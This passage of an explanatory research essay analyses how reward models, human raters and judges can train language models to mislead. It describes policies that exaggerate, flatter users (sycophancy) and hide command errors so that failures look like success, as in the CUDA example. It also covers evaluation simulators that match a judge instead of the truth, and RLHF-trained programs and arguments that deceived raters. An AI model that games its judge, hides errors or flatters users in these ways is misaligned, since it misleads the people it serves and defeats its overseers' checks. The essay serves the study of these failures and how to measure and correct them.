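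A more careful judge would realise that an honest answer already takes the plan into account, and would combine only the answer and z. With equal precisions, the judge's estimate is then (2a + z)/3, which differs from the answer by a third of the distance between a and z. The policy does best by answering with its best guess of z, which is its honest estimate of 25. The judge is therefore right to trust the answer, and the policy has no reason to distort it. This works only if the judge has some check on the answer, such as z, because otherwise the judge's estimate would equal the answer and every answer would earn the full reward.

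The arrangement is fragile because it depends on what the judge believes about the policy, and a mild suspicion of flattery can produce a large exaggeration. Suppose the judge thinks the policy puts a weight of 0.4 on its reading of the code, when an honest policy would put 0.5. If the policy honestly answers 25, the judge infers that its reading of the code was 32.5 hours. Averaging that with the plan's 20 and a check that the policy expects to be 25 gives 25.8, so a higher answer would score better. The answer equals the judge's expected estimate only at 30, where the policy ignores the plan altogether.

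To find this answer, the policy needs a third-order belief, a prediction of what the judge thinks about how the policy answers. Raters do seem to hold such views. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar and Deshmukh, 2025) reports a study in which human raters' beliefs about the abilities of the AI system in training significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and simple interventions could change those beliefs.

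*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers raters who see only part of what a policy does, and shows that standard training then favours the policy that looks best to them. Raters who knew the exact policy and reasoned flawlessly could give correct feedback without watching, by working out how well the policy does on average, but the paper calls this case unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that developers instead model what evaluators believe about the AI's behaviour and interpret their feedback in that light.

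Changing what the policy gains from can reverse the distortion. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026), the closest existing work, describes a company that wants users to believe its model is as reliable on their topic as on the advertised ones. Users know the model's reporting rule but not its reliability. A reliable model gives less weight to what users already believed, so its answers are bolder, and a less reliable model can resemble it by exaggerating.

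In Cheng and Reshidi's main example, a model should put a weight of 0.3 on its own evidence, while a model of the advertised quality would put 0.97. If users never check answers, the model does best to multiply every departure from their prior belief by about 1.8. This factor falls to 1.19 if users check a quarter of all answers and to 1.06 if they check every one, but it never reaches 1, the value for honest reporting. If users instead rarely check answers that match their expectations and check up to a quarter of the surprising ones, the model does best to shade about 85% of its assessments towards what the user already believes, even though it gets no reward for agreement itself.

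Checking more often therefore does not necessarily produce honest answers, and a description of a training set-up should record both which answers the judge checks and how good the check is. The result is about a company's reputation with its users, so it applies to training only where the reward depends on how competent the policy seems.

### Where higher orders come from

Predicting a frozen reward model takes a single step, but more steps arise when raters gain from agreeing with one another. In the Morris–Shin equilibrium, an agreement weight of r has the same effect as multiplying the precision of private evidence by 1 − r. If the policy's reward depends on its distance from such a rater's number, the weight on x becomes

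[ γ(1 − r) / (α + γ(1 − r)) ] · [ β / (α + β) ]

With equal precisions and r = 0.8, this is 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12, a third of its value when the rater cares only about accuracy. The policy's answer falls from 22.5 to 20.8 hours.

Raters may also care more about agreeing with some colleagues than with others. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) finds that a player relies more on the shared signal the more they want to match others, the more those others want to match people in turn, and so on through the network. A rater who cares little about agreement may still follow the guidelines closely because a supervisor does.

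If raters gain only from agreement (r = 1), the formula no longer picks out a single answer, since they can agree on anything. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, discuss students who grade one another's essays. An essay's length and formatting may be unrelated to its quality, but they are visible at a glance and look the same to every grader, so students can coordinate on them without reading the essay. Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can guarantee that careful, honest grading is the most rewarding equilibrium for everyone if the rule uses only the graders' reports and no prior knowledge of how their evidence is distributed.

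In the terms of the finance models, essay length is a shared signal with zero precision. Graders can use it to predict one another's grades perfectly, even though it is useless for estimating quality. Gao and colleagues' preferred remedy is to compare graders with a trusted evaluator on some essays and pay them a flat amount for the rest, so that they gain nothing from matching one another.

Chains of evaluators are another source of higher orders. *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (Golub and Morris, 2020) describes Ann, who mainly wants to match Bob, who mainly wants to match Charlie. Ann's choice depends on what she expects Bob to expect Charlie to believe. In the training set-up described earlier, the policy is in Ann's position, and the reward model, the rater and the expert come next in the chain.

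Suppose each party in a chain has independent evidence of its own besides the shared signal, and aims to match the next party's estimate. The weight on the policy's private signal is then a product with one factor for each party:

[ β₁ / (α + β₁) ] · [ β₂ / (α + β₂) ] · … · [ βₖ / (α + βₖ) ]

With one policy and one judge, the product has k = 2. When all the private precisions are equal, the product is the power μ^k that Allen and colleagues derived for average expectations. With four parties and every precision equal to 1, the weight is 1/16, and the policy estimates 20.6 hours for a task that it believes will take 25. If any party in the chain has no independent evidence, the weight is zero, however much the others know.

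Every party reduces the policy's weight only when each has evidence that its neighbours lack. For example, raters may look things up, while the reward model uses information from its earlier training that the raters don't have. If the reward model instead has all the evidence that the raters used, it can reproduce their estimate exactly, and its factor drops out of the product. If it has only part of their evidence, its best guess of their estimate is its own best guess of θ, and the raters' factor drops out.

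If all parties start from the same prior beliefs, private evidence stops affecting the outcome of a very long chain, as with repeated average expectations. Golub and Morris prove that this holds regardless of who wants to match whom. If the priors differ, the worst-informed party can dominate, which they call the "tyranny of the least-informed". When everyone else has much more precise evidence, the outcome approaches that party's prior, even if its own evidence is also good.

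These theorems apply in the limit where parties care almost entirely about matching, and the second also requires everyone to put some weight on everyone else. A training chain has a few links, runs in one direction and ends with an expert who predicts nobody, so the product formula is the better guide to the size of the effect.

Parties higher up a chain may also weaken it themselves. Overcoming Bias asks why real bosses make their opinions so clear to subordinates when the simple model implies that they should hide them. One suggested answer is that bosses have their own bosses, who compare each boss's views with those of the staff, so a boss looks better when the staff agree. Similarly, a guideline author whose employer measures success by agreement among raters could raise that figure by telling raters what to conclude, but the raters would then no longer provide independent evidence.

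### Where the comparison with finance fails

A policy often faces a single judge, whose errors don't cancel out as the private errors of many traders in a market largely do. If a frozen reward model scores answers to the same question many times, its scores gradually reveal J, including the error in z. The policy can then learn to answer exactly J, and its private signal no longer affects its answer. Similarly, if the judge's errors follow a pattern, such as always underestimating long tasks, the policy can learn the pattern and apply it to new questions. The two-factor formula fits best when the question is new and the judge's errors are unpredictable.

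Many answers are not numbers, so a policy cannot always give a weighted average; it has to choose between Harrisburg and Philadelphia, for example. A judge might accept only "Philadelphia" as the capital of Pennsylvania unless a look-up, which succeeds with probability q, reveals the right answer. A policy that is certain the capital is Harrisburg does best to say so only if q is above 50%. If it is 80% sure of Harrisburg and puts the other 20% on Philadelphia, q must be above 62.5%. As the look-up improves, the best answer remains "Philadelphia" until q passes the threshold and then switches to "Harrisburg", whereas a numerical answer would shift gradually.

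The direction of the distortion can also differ between models. Cheng and Reshidi compare their model with an earlier one by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, in which a source names one of two possibilities. In the earlier model, a source that wants to seem well informed leans towards what its audience expects. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, where answers are numerical, a source with the same aim exaggerates if the rate of checking is constant.

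Finally, the formulas describe the best-rewarded answer, which training may not reach, partly because of the penalty for moving away from the original policy. Suppose the policy's answers initially vary around its honest estimate of 25 with a variance of 1, and the reward is minus the squared distance from J. With a penalty weight of λ = 2, even training that fully maximizes the reward minus the penalty moves the average answer only to 23.75, halfway between 25 and the best-rewarded answer of 22.5.

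Small models may also learn too little for the judge to make a difference. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies with either a language-model judge or reference answers. After 150 training steps, the most probable answers of a policy with 0.5 billion parameters were not detectably more accurate with either method. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 percentage points with the reference answers but showed no detectable gain with the judge, so the judge can explain the lack of progress only for the larger policy. At one point that judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28, which is 41.

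The training method also matters, and the finance models include nothing like it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the preference labels, then treated each in turn as the truth and optimised policies against the other nine. A reward model's accuracy correlated more strongly with the quality of the resulting policy when the method was picking the highest-scoring of several answers (0.75, by rank) than when it was reinforcement learning (0.61). With either method, reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

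## Conditions under which the verdict and the truth come apart

A trained policy may rarely give a wrong answer even when that answer earns the highest reward. How often it does depends on how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, how the rewards of all its possible answers compare, how much of its behaviour the judge can see, and whether it is later given questions unlike those in training. Researchers have proved theorems about each of these factors, and a designer can measure most of them.

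### Optimisation pressure

Training that reaches its maximum reweights the starting policy's answers exponentially by their reward:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / λ ) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers often call the penalty weight λ the temperature, and a lower temperature means stronger pressure towards high rewards.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example of sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. A user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. Suppose the starting policy agrees with probability 0.3 and gives the true answer, no, with probability 0.7, and the reward model scores agreement at 1.0 and the true answer at 0.4. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.6/λ), which is 1.8 at λ = 1 and 7.4 at λ = 0.3. The table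 shows the resulting probability of agreement for this policy and for one that starts out giving the true answer with probability 0.99.

| Agreement before training | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 76% | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 80% |

Real policies can phrase each answer in many ways, and the reward depends on the phrasing. Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for this case. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the user, let m₁ be the average of exp(r/λ) among those answers, and let m₀ be the same average among the others. Training then changes the share of agreement by

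p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Shapira and colleagues note that the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting policy is confident, which nearly removes the effect. The second row of the table shows that this protection holds at λ = 1 but fails at λ = 0.1.

Under very weak pressure, comparing m₁ with m₀ amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. Under strong pressure, the few highest-scoring answers dominate both m₁ and m₀, and the direction of the change can reverse. Suppose every true answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is persuasive enough to score 3. The true answers have the higher average reward, and training with weak pressure (λ = 2) lowers the share of agreement from 30% to 26%. Training with stronger pressure (λ = 0.5) raises it from 30% to 71%. A developer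 who tested this reward model under weak pressure would see sycophancy fall and could wrongly expect it to keep falling as the pressure increased.

A developer can also apply pressure without any training, by drawing N answers from the policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. In the first example, this best-of-N method returns the true answer only if all N draws are true, so with four draws the user gets the agreeing answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards. If agreement scored 0.41 instead of 1.0, the result with four draws would still be 76%, whereas training at λ = 0.3 would barely move the policy from 30%. A reward model's accuracy also depends only on order, which may help explain why Wen and colleagues found accuracy a better guide to best-of-N than to reinforcement learning.

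To check this condition, a designer needs questions with known answers, a sample of the starting policy's responses to them, and the reward model's scores for those responses. The designer averages exp(r/λ) separately over the right and wrong responses, using the temperature planned for training. Comparing the two averages gives the predicted direction of change. The estimate is least reliable under strong optimization pressure, because it then depends on rare high-scoring responses that a small sample may miss.

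### How raters' choices produce the tilt

Optimization pressure amplifies agreement only if the reward model already gives higher rewards to answers that agree with the user, a pattern it learns in RLHF from raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. With unlimited data and raters who fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward for the agreeing answers minus the average reward for the correcting ones equals the average log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer.

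The share of comparisons that agreement wins therefore does not determine the sign of this gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 2%. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, at about −0.02, because the tenth answer's large deficit outweighs the small advantages of the other nine. Despite this negative average, training at λ = 1 raises the share of agreement from 30% to 37% if the corrections all have the same reward, because the terrible answers almost disappear while the other agreeing answers keep their advantage. The theorem about average rewards applies only to very weak pressure, so comparing m₁ with m₀ remains the safer check.

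Raters' choices may also fail to fit any set of scores, for example if most prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement to correction are 0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives corrections the higher average reward. They prove that the difference in average reward has the same sign as the average log-odds once the log-odds exceed a bound that grows with the model's error. If all preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the model's estimates of them are off by 2 percentage points on average, the bound is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22.

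A rater may prefer an answer that agrees with the user, either out of politeness or because the rater shares the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as when a chatbot's users give the feedback.

Researchers tested how often reward models give higher scores to responses written to support the user than to responses written to be accurate. They used factual questions to which earlier researchers had added a user's mistaken suggestion, or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. For each reward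 model, the supportive responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts.

The two sets of instructions may have changed more than whether responses agreed with the user. Responses written to support the user could also be warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. A few questions, such as one about the model's favourite colour, also have no fact to correct. So the 30–40% figure is a rough estimate for small public reward models, and developers' own reward models may do better or worse.

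In a second experiment, they sorted the prompts by the sign of the measured gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, this result mainly shows that its preference for or against agreement carries over from one model's responses to another's. Increasing N also made answers more accurate on most prompts. The second model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but this is a single comparison.

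### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

λ · ln( m₁ / m₀ )

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example about muscle and fat, this comes to 0.6 at any temperature. It lowers the reward for agreement from 1.0 to 0.4, so both answers earn the same and their probabilities stay at 30% and 70%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy did, the penalty leads to the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. A developer who wants less sycophancy than the starting policy had needs a larger penalty.

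The penalty formula requires someone to know which users' beliefs are false. Where developers know this, they already have the information an answer key would provide, so the penalty is most useful if a single value set on those prompts also works on prompts without known answers. The formula also requires a detector of agreement, and a policy in training may learn to endorse beliefs in wording the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a policy with it. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

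### What the judge cannot see

A rater can read the whole answer to a question about muscle and fat, but when a policy installs software or edits files, the rater may see only a log of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* models a rater who uses such a log to form a belief about the hidden events, then scores the policy by the expected value of those events. A policy's apparent value is its average score from this rater. Its true value is the average score it would get from a rater who saw everything.

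The two differ when the rater overestimates or underestimates what happened. Averaged over everything the policy does,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

where each term on the right counts only the cases in which the rater errs in that direction. The paper compares the policy that looks best with the policy that is truly best, and defines two ways in which the first can go wrong:

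- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the truly best one and causes more overestimation.
- Overjustification: the policy causes less underestimation than the truly best one, but has a lower true value. A doctoral student does something similar by spending a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Under the main theorem, if the best-looking policy and the truly best policy differ in both apparent and true value, the best-looking one shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the left-hand side of the equation grows. The right-hand side must grow too, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater and does not imply intent.

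In the paper's main example, a policy installs a graphics driver and then chooses whether to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. It can stop, attempt the installation openly, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. Stopping is worth 1, a successful installation 11, an open failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. A rater who sees this log and assigns probability s to a hidden failure values it at (1 − s) · 1 + s · (−5) = 1 − 6s.

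The table gives the true and apparent value of each behaviour in two cases. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and the rater's suspicion s is 0.5. In the second, it succeeds one time in ten and s is 0.9.

| After installing the driver | Case 1: true | Case 1: apparent | Case 2: true | Case 2: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
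| Install with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, open installation is the best policy, but hiding errors gets a higher rating because the rater values the ambiguous log at −2 and an open failure at −4. This is deceptive inflation, and it occurs even though the rater thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. Hiding errors gets the higher rating unless s exceeds 5/6. In simulations with an artificial rater, the trained policy switched from hiding errors to open installation where the theory predicted.

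In the second case, the installation will probably fail, so stopping is best. But the rater is now so suspicious that stopping looks terrible, and the policy attempts a bad installation without hiding errors to avoid suspicion, which is overjustification. No level of suspicion leads the policy to stop, because an installation with hidden errors ends either in a visible success or in the same log as stopping, so it always looks better than stopping. Making the rater more suspicious only replaces deceptive inflation with overjustification.

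A designer can check for this condition without knowing what raters believe, by listing behaviours that differ in value but leave the same record. If the reward depends only on the record, it cannot rank these behaviours correctly. In this example, showing raters each command's exit code, which indicates whether the command failed, would remove the problem by letting them distinguish a hidden failure from stopping.

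The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a rater who consistently weighs expected values, and training that reaches the policy that looks best to the rater. Training may not reach that policy if the starting policy almost never hides error messages.

### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

A developer who knew what the rater believed could treat the score as a judgment of the events the rater imagined instead of the events that took place. *When Your AIs Deceive You* tests this correction in four small simulations, using the artificial rater's exact beliefs. Standard training missed the best policy in all four, while training with the correction found it in three. The paper attributes one of these successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the answer.

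The correction failed in the first case of the table, where the policy kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the policy hid errors, so the developer can learn only an average value for the two kinds of success from the feedback. A reward function can greatly overvalue success with hidden errors and still fit all of the rater's choices. More feedback of the same kind cannot correct this overvaluation, even if the developer knows the rater's beliefs perfectly.

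Nobody can write down the probability a real rater assigns to each possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* therefore assumes that raters judge behaviour by a limited number of features. For code, these might be validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. The rater's score is a weighted sum of the features they believe are present, and the developer tries to recover the weights.

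Suppose a rater gives a valid piece of code a score of 1 without noticing that it contains a vulnerability. If the rater never notices vulnerabilities in any code, the scores contain no information about how much a vulnerability should count, and a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities fits them as well as one that punishes vulnerabilities. But if the rater notices a vulnerability in a second, equally valid piece and gives it −2, the weight of a vulnerability must be −3. The developer can then correct the first piece's score from 1 to −2, even though the rater missed its vulnerability.

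In general, the feedback determines the true values if adding and subtracting the features the rater perceives in the scored examples can reproduce the actual features of every possible behaviour. The designer can therefore check that the rater recognises every feature that matters in at least some examples, and in combinations that separate it from the others.

The method also needs information that may be hard to obtain. The developer has to know which features matter to the rater, which ones the rater perceived in each example, and which ones were present. In the code example, the developer has to learn from a source other than the rater that the first piece contains a vulnerability. The method can then help decide how bad the vulnerability is, but it cannot be used to find it.

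The paper relaxes these requirements somewhat by letting a developer use a larger set of features than the rater does, as long as some weighting of them reproduces both the true values and the rater's scores. The larger set may leave more weights undetermined, so it can require more varied feedback. The paper suggests that the internal representations of large pretrained models could supply such a set, because researchers have found that linear maps can translate parts of these representations into features people recognise. The paper supports this proposal with theorems and small worked examples, but doesn't include an experiment on a real rater.

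### Eliciting latent knowledge

Traders in the finance models respond to payoffs they will receive. A deployed policy usually gets no reward for its answers, so its behaviour depends on whether it learned during training to tell the truth or to say what the judge would believe.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and people check on the diamond through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and places a photograph of it in front of the camera, the system may have evidence of the theft that the people lack. The people want to train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from its own knowledge, but they can reward only answers that look right to them. Knowledge is latent in this sense when the people asking cannot observe the fact themselves.

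Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if the policy considers it the most probable answer. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record and repeats one of his rare mistakes is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues show that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable policy whose information determines the answer. If the judge always knew the truth, rewarding true answers would therefore also reward honesty in such a policy.

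Their first theorem about fallible judges is that if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable policy is an evaluation simulator. A judge makes a learnable mistake when the policy's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. A policy is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under all the conditions in question.

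Suppose a policy labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an engineer judges whether each label is right. If the engineer misjudges a random 10% of the code, the most likely verdict is still the true one, so the mistakes are not learnable. But if the engineer overlooks a certain kind of fault 60% of the time, and the policy can recognise that kind, the policy gets the most reward by labelling such code "correct". If the engineer overlooked it only 40% of the time, the honest label would still get more reward. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out the problem. An engineer who is right about 97% of all code still makes learnable mistakes if the other 3% comes from a recognisable 5% of cases. A designer can check for this by sorting the judge's errors on questions with known answers into kinds that the policy could recognise, and looking for any kind on which the judge is wrong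 more often than right.

The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, because a policy that earns the most reward has to match the most likely verdict. Its strong conclusion depends on requiring maximal reward, which real training relaxes. Suppose the starting policy labels the overlooked kind of fault "faulty" 95% of the time, and each accepted label earns a reward of 1. The label "correct" then earns 0.6 on average and "faulty" earns 0.4. By the exponential formula, the wrong label's share rises from 5% to only 9% at λ = 0.3, but to 74% at λ = 0.05. How far the policy shifts toward a learnable mistake therefore depends on the pressure and the starting policy.

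### A judge who makes no mistakes in training

A developer might keep the engineer's mistakes out of training by using only code that the engineer can judge perfectly. After training, the policy may meet code with subtle faults that the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues point out that two policies earn full reward throughout such training: one labels the code accurately, and the other gives the label the engineer would give. They differ only on code with subtle faults, which the first policy labels "faulty" and the second labels "correct".

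Their second theorem generalises the example. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes some under other conditions, and the training method does not favour any of the policies that are equally capable in training. The method may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest policy. The proof constructs two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the judge, and shows that the same behaviour is best for both during training. The rewards cannot distinguish the two goals, so a policy may match the judge when the goals later diverge.

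The theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two policies if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. This definition makes the theorem nearly circular, because it comes close to assuming its conclusion that developers cannot rule out a simulator. But the theorem also explains why they cannot rule one out from rewards alone. Both policies receive the maximum reward, however many examples the developers collect under the same conditions.

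Actual training methods favour some policies over others even when those policies give the same answers to every training question. A policy starts with tendencies from earlier training, and the method reaches some solutions more easily than others. A simulator has to predict the engineer as well as assess the code, so it is less likely to emerge if training favours simple computations. But a language model that has learned to imitate many human writers may already have most of what it needs to predict an engineer. The exponential formula does not determine whether training favours the simulator or the honest policy, because it treats each question separately and the two give the same training answers. If someone could show that a particular method reliably favours honest policies, the theorem would not apply to it.

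Developers can also change the training conditions by planting subtle faults in the code. They then know the right labels even where the engineer would miss the fault, and can reward "faulty", so a policy that imitates only the engineer loses reward. But the judge now consists of the engineer and the record of planted faults, and a policy can learn to predict this combined judge. If there are natural faults that the combined judge would miss, the theorem applies again, though to fewer cases. How much this method helps depends on how closely the planted faults resemble the natural ones.

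The theorems cover only training that rewards or punishes what a policy does. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might also use feedback based on a policy's internal workings, if researchers could read its beliefs from them. Their model leaves out some difficulties that could make the task harder. They assume that the developer and the policy describe the world with the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. They also assume that the judge reasons from a correct picture of the world and errs only because it lacks information.

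The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty based on behaviour alone. Despite the paper's title, it does not show that honest policies are impossible or even unusual. It is consistent with a training method that produces an evaluation simulator anywhere from once in a million runs to every time. The proof uses no information about the starting policy, the amount of data or the design of the network, so it cannot be used to estimate how often simulators arise. Estimating that rate requires testing trained policies on questions that the judge gets wrong but someone else knows the answer to.

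## Human raters as judges

To find out whether training on approval teaches a policy to mislead people, researchers need questions that raters often get wrong but whose answers somebody else has established. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, took such questions from two existing datasets. (This is a different group from Wen, Lou and colleagues, who compared reward models.)

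In the reading task, a policy answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Readers without a time limit had established which option was correct. In the programming task, the policy wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

No person scored answers during training. For the reading task, the group tried two reward models in separate runs. The general model predicted which answers visitors would prefer on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The task-specific model predicted how people would judge arguments about such passages. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The group chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple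 tests per program.

People then judged the answers the policy gave before and after training to 250 questions per dataset. For reading, 35 raters had three minutes per question and saw the passage, both options, and the policy's answer and argument. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Rater error, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
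|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up less accurate than chance. They put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards (558 seconds, up from 540).

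The policies had invented evidence even before training, but afterwards the invented evidence was more plausible and the arguments were more consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a rater wrote, but afterwards some passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote.

### What the policy and the reward model could see

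In 2025, other researchers who had planned to build on this experiment examined its code. They found that the raters had seen the passage, but during training both reward models scored arguments given only the question and the two options. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. The researchers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. It classified 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions as unanswerable from the shortened passage.

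Under these conditions the policy could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it. When the researchers reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. In terms of the model of the programmer's hours, the policy's private signal and the judge's check both had almost no precision, so there was little to reward except how convincing an argument sounded.

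The researchers then fixed the run that used the general reward model. They gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching the policy from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, a model that accepts longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, to just over 70%, compared with about 50% at the end of the original run, which is the level of guessing.

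Another run kept the new model and instructions but again withheld the text that had been missing from the original run. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. In the original run, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not. The missing text alone cannot explain that fall, so the older model or the original instructions must have contributed. The researchers lacked the computing budget to find out which.

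The original group replied that the limited information was intended, because the reward model was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long passage. Earlier debate experiments had also withheld the passage from judges. The group added that many developers' training software cuts long inputs short. It also said that it had neither explicitly rewarded deception nor prompted for it.

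This defends the uninformed judge better than the uninformed policy. Some raters are hurried, but a developer who wanted correct answers would let the policy read the passage. The judges in the earlier debate experiments also had help, such as a tool that marked which quotations appeared in the text. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had presented their set-up as standard without mentioning either restriction.

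On the reading task with the general reward model, the claim that ordinary RLHF makes a policy more persuasive but not more accurate did not hold up after the repairs. The results still support a narrower finding, that a policy trained against a judge that cannot check its answers learned arguments that also misled people who had the passage in front of them. The re-examination used no human raters, so nobody knows whether the repaired policy's remaining errors are more convincing than before. Nobody has repaired the run with the task-specific reward model, but it had the same gaps, so it supports at most the same narrow finding.

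The programming result holds up best. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a 384-token limit on answers may have encouraged dense code, but even the critics doubted that these flaws explained most of the effect. The reward was also a realistic imitation of the raters. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the raters themselves. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate comes from ten students and one small model.

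### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Another case comes from a commercial release, which involved real users but no controlled comparison. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used through ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

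The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no experiment that separates the changes, so it is unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed. These ratings come from the kind of judge that worried Shapira and colleagues, a user who rates the answer to their own prompt and may share the misconception in it.

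Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The company judged such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new reward relied on much the same user judgments, so the trial was unlikely to reveal errors in them. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

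Two days after the rollout, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Most of these changes apply to the review before release. The company addressed the reward itself in a shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which a forum post reproduces. It admitted there that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

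### Sycophancy in current models

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each message described a decision and the way the user was leaning. All 102 models offered more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. The study measured slant in advice, which can occur without any false statements.

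Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to answers that were too discouraging or moralising. A developer who penalises agreement should therefore also measure unwarranted disagreement.

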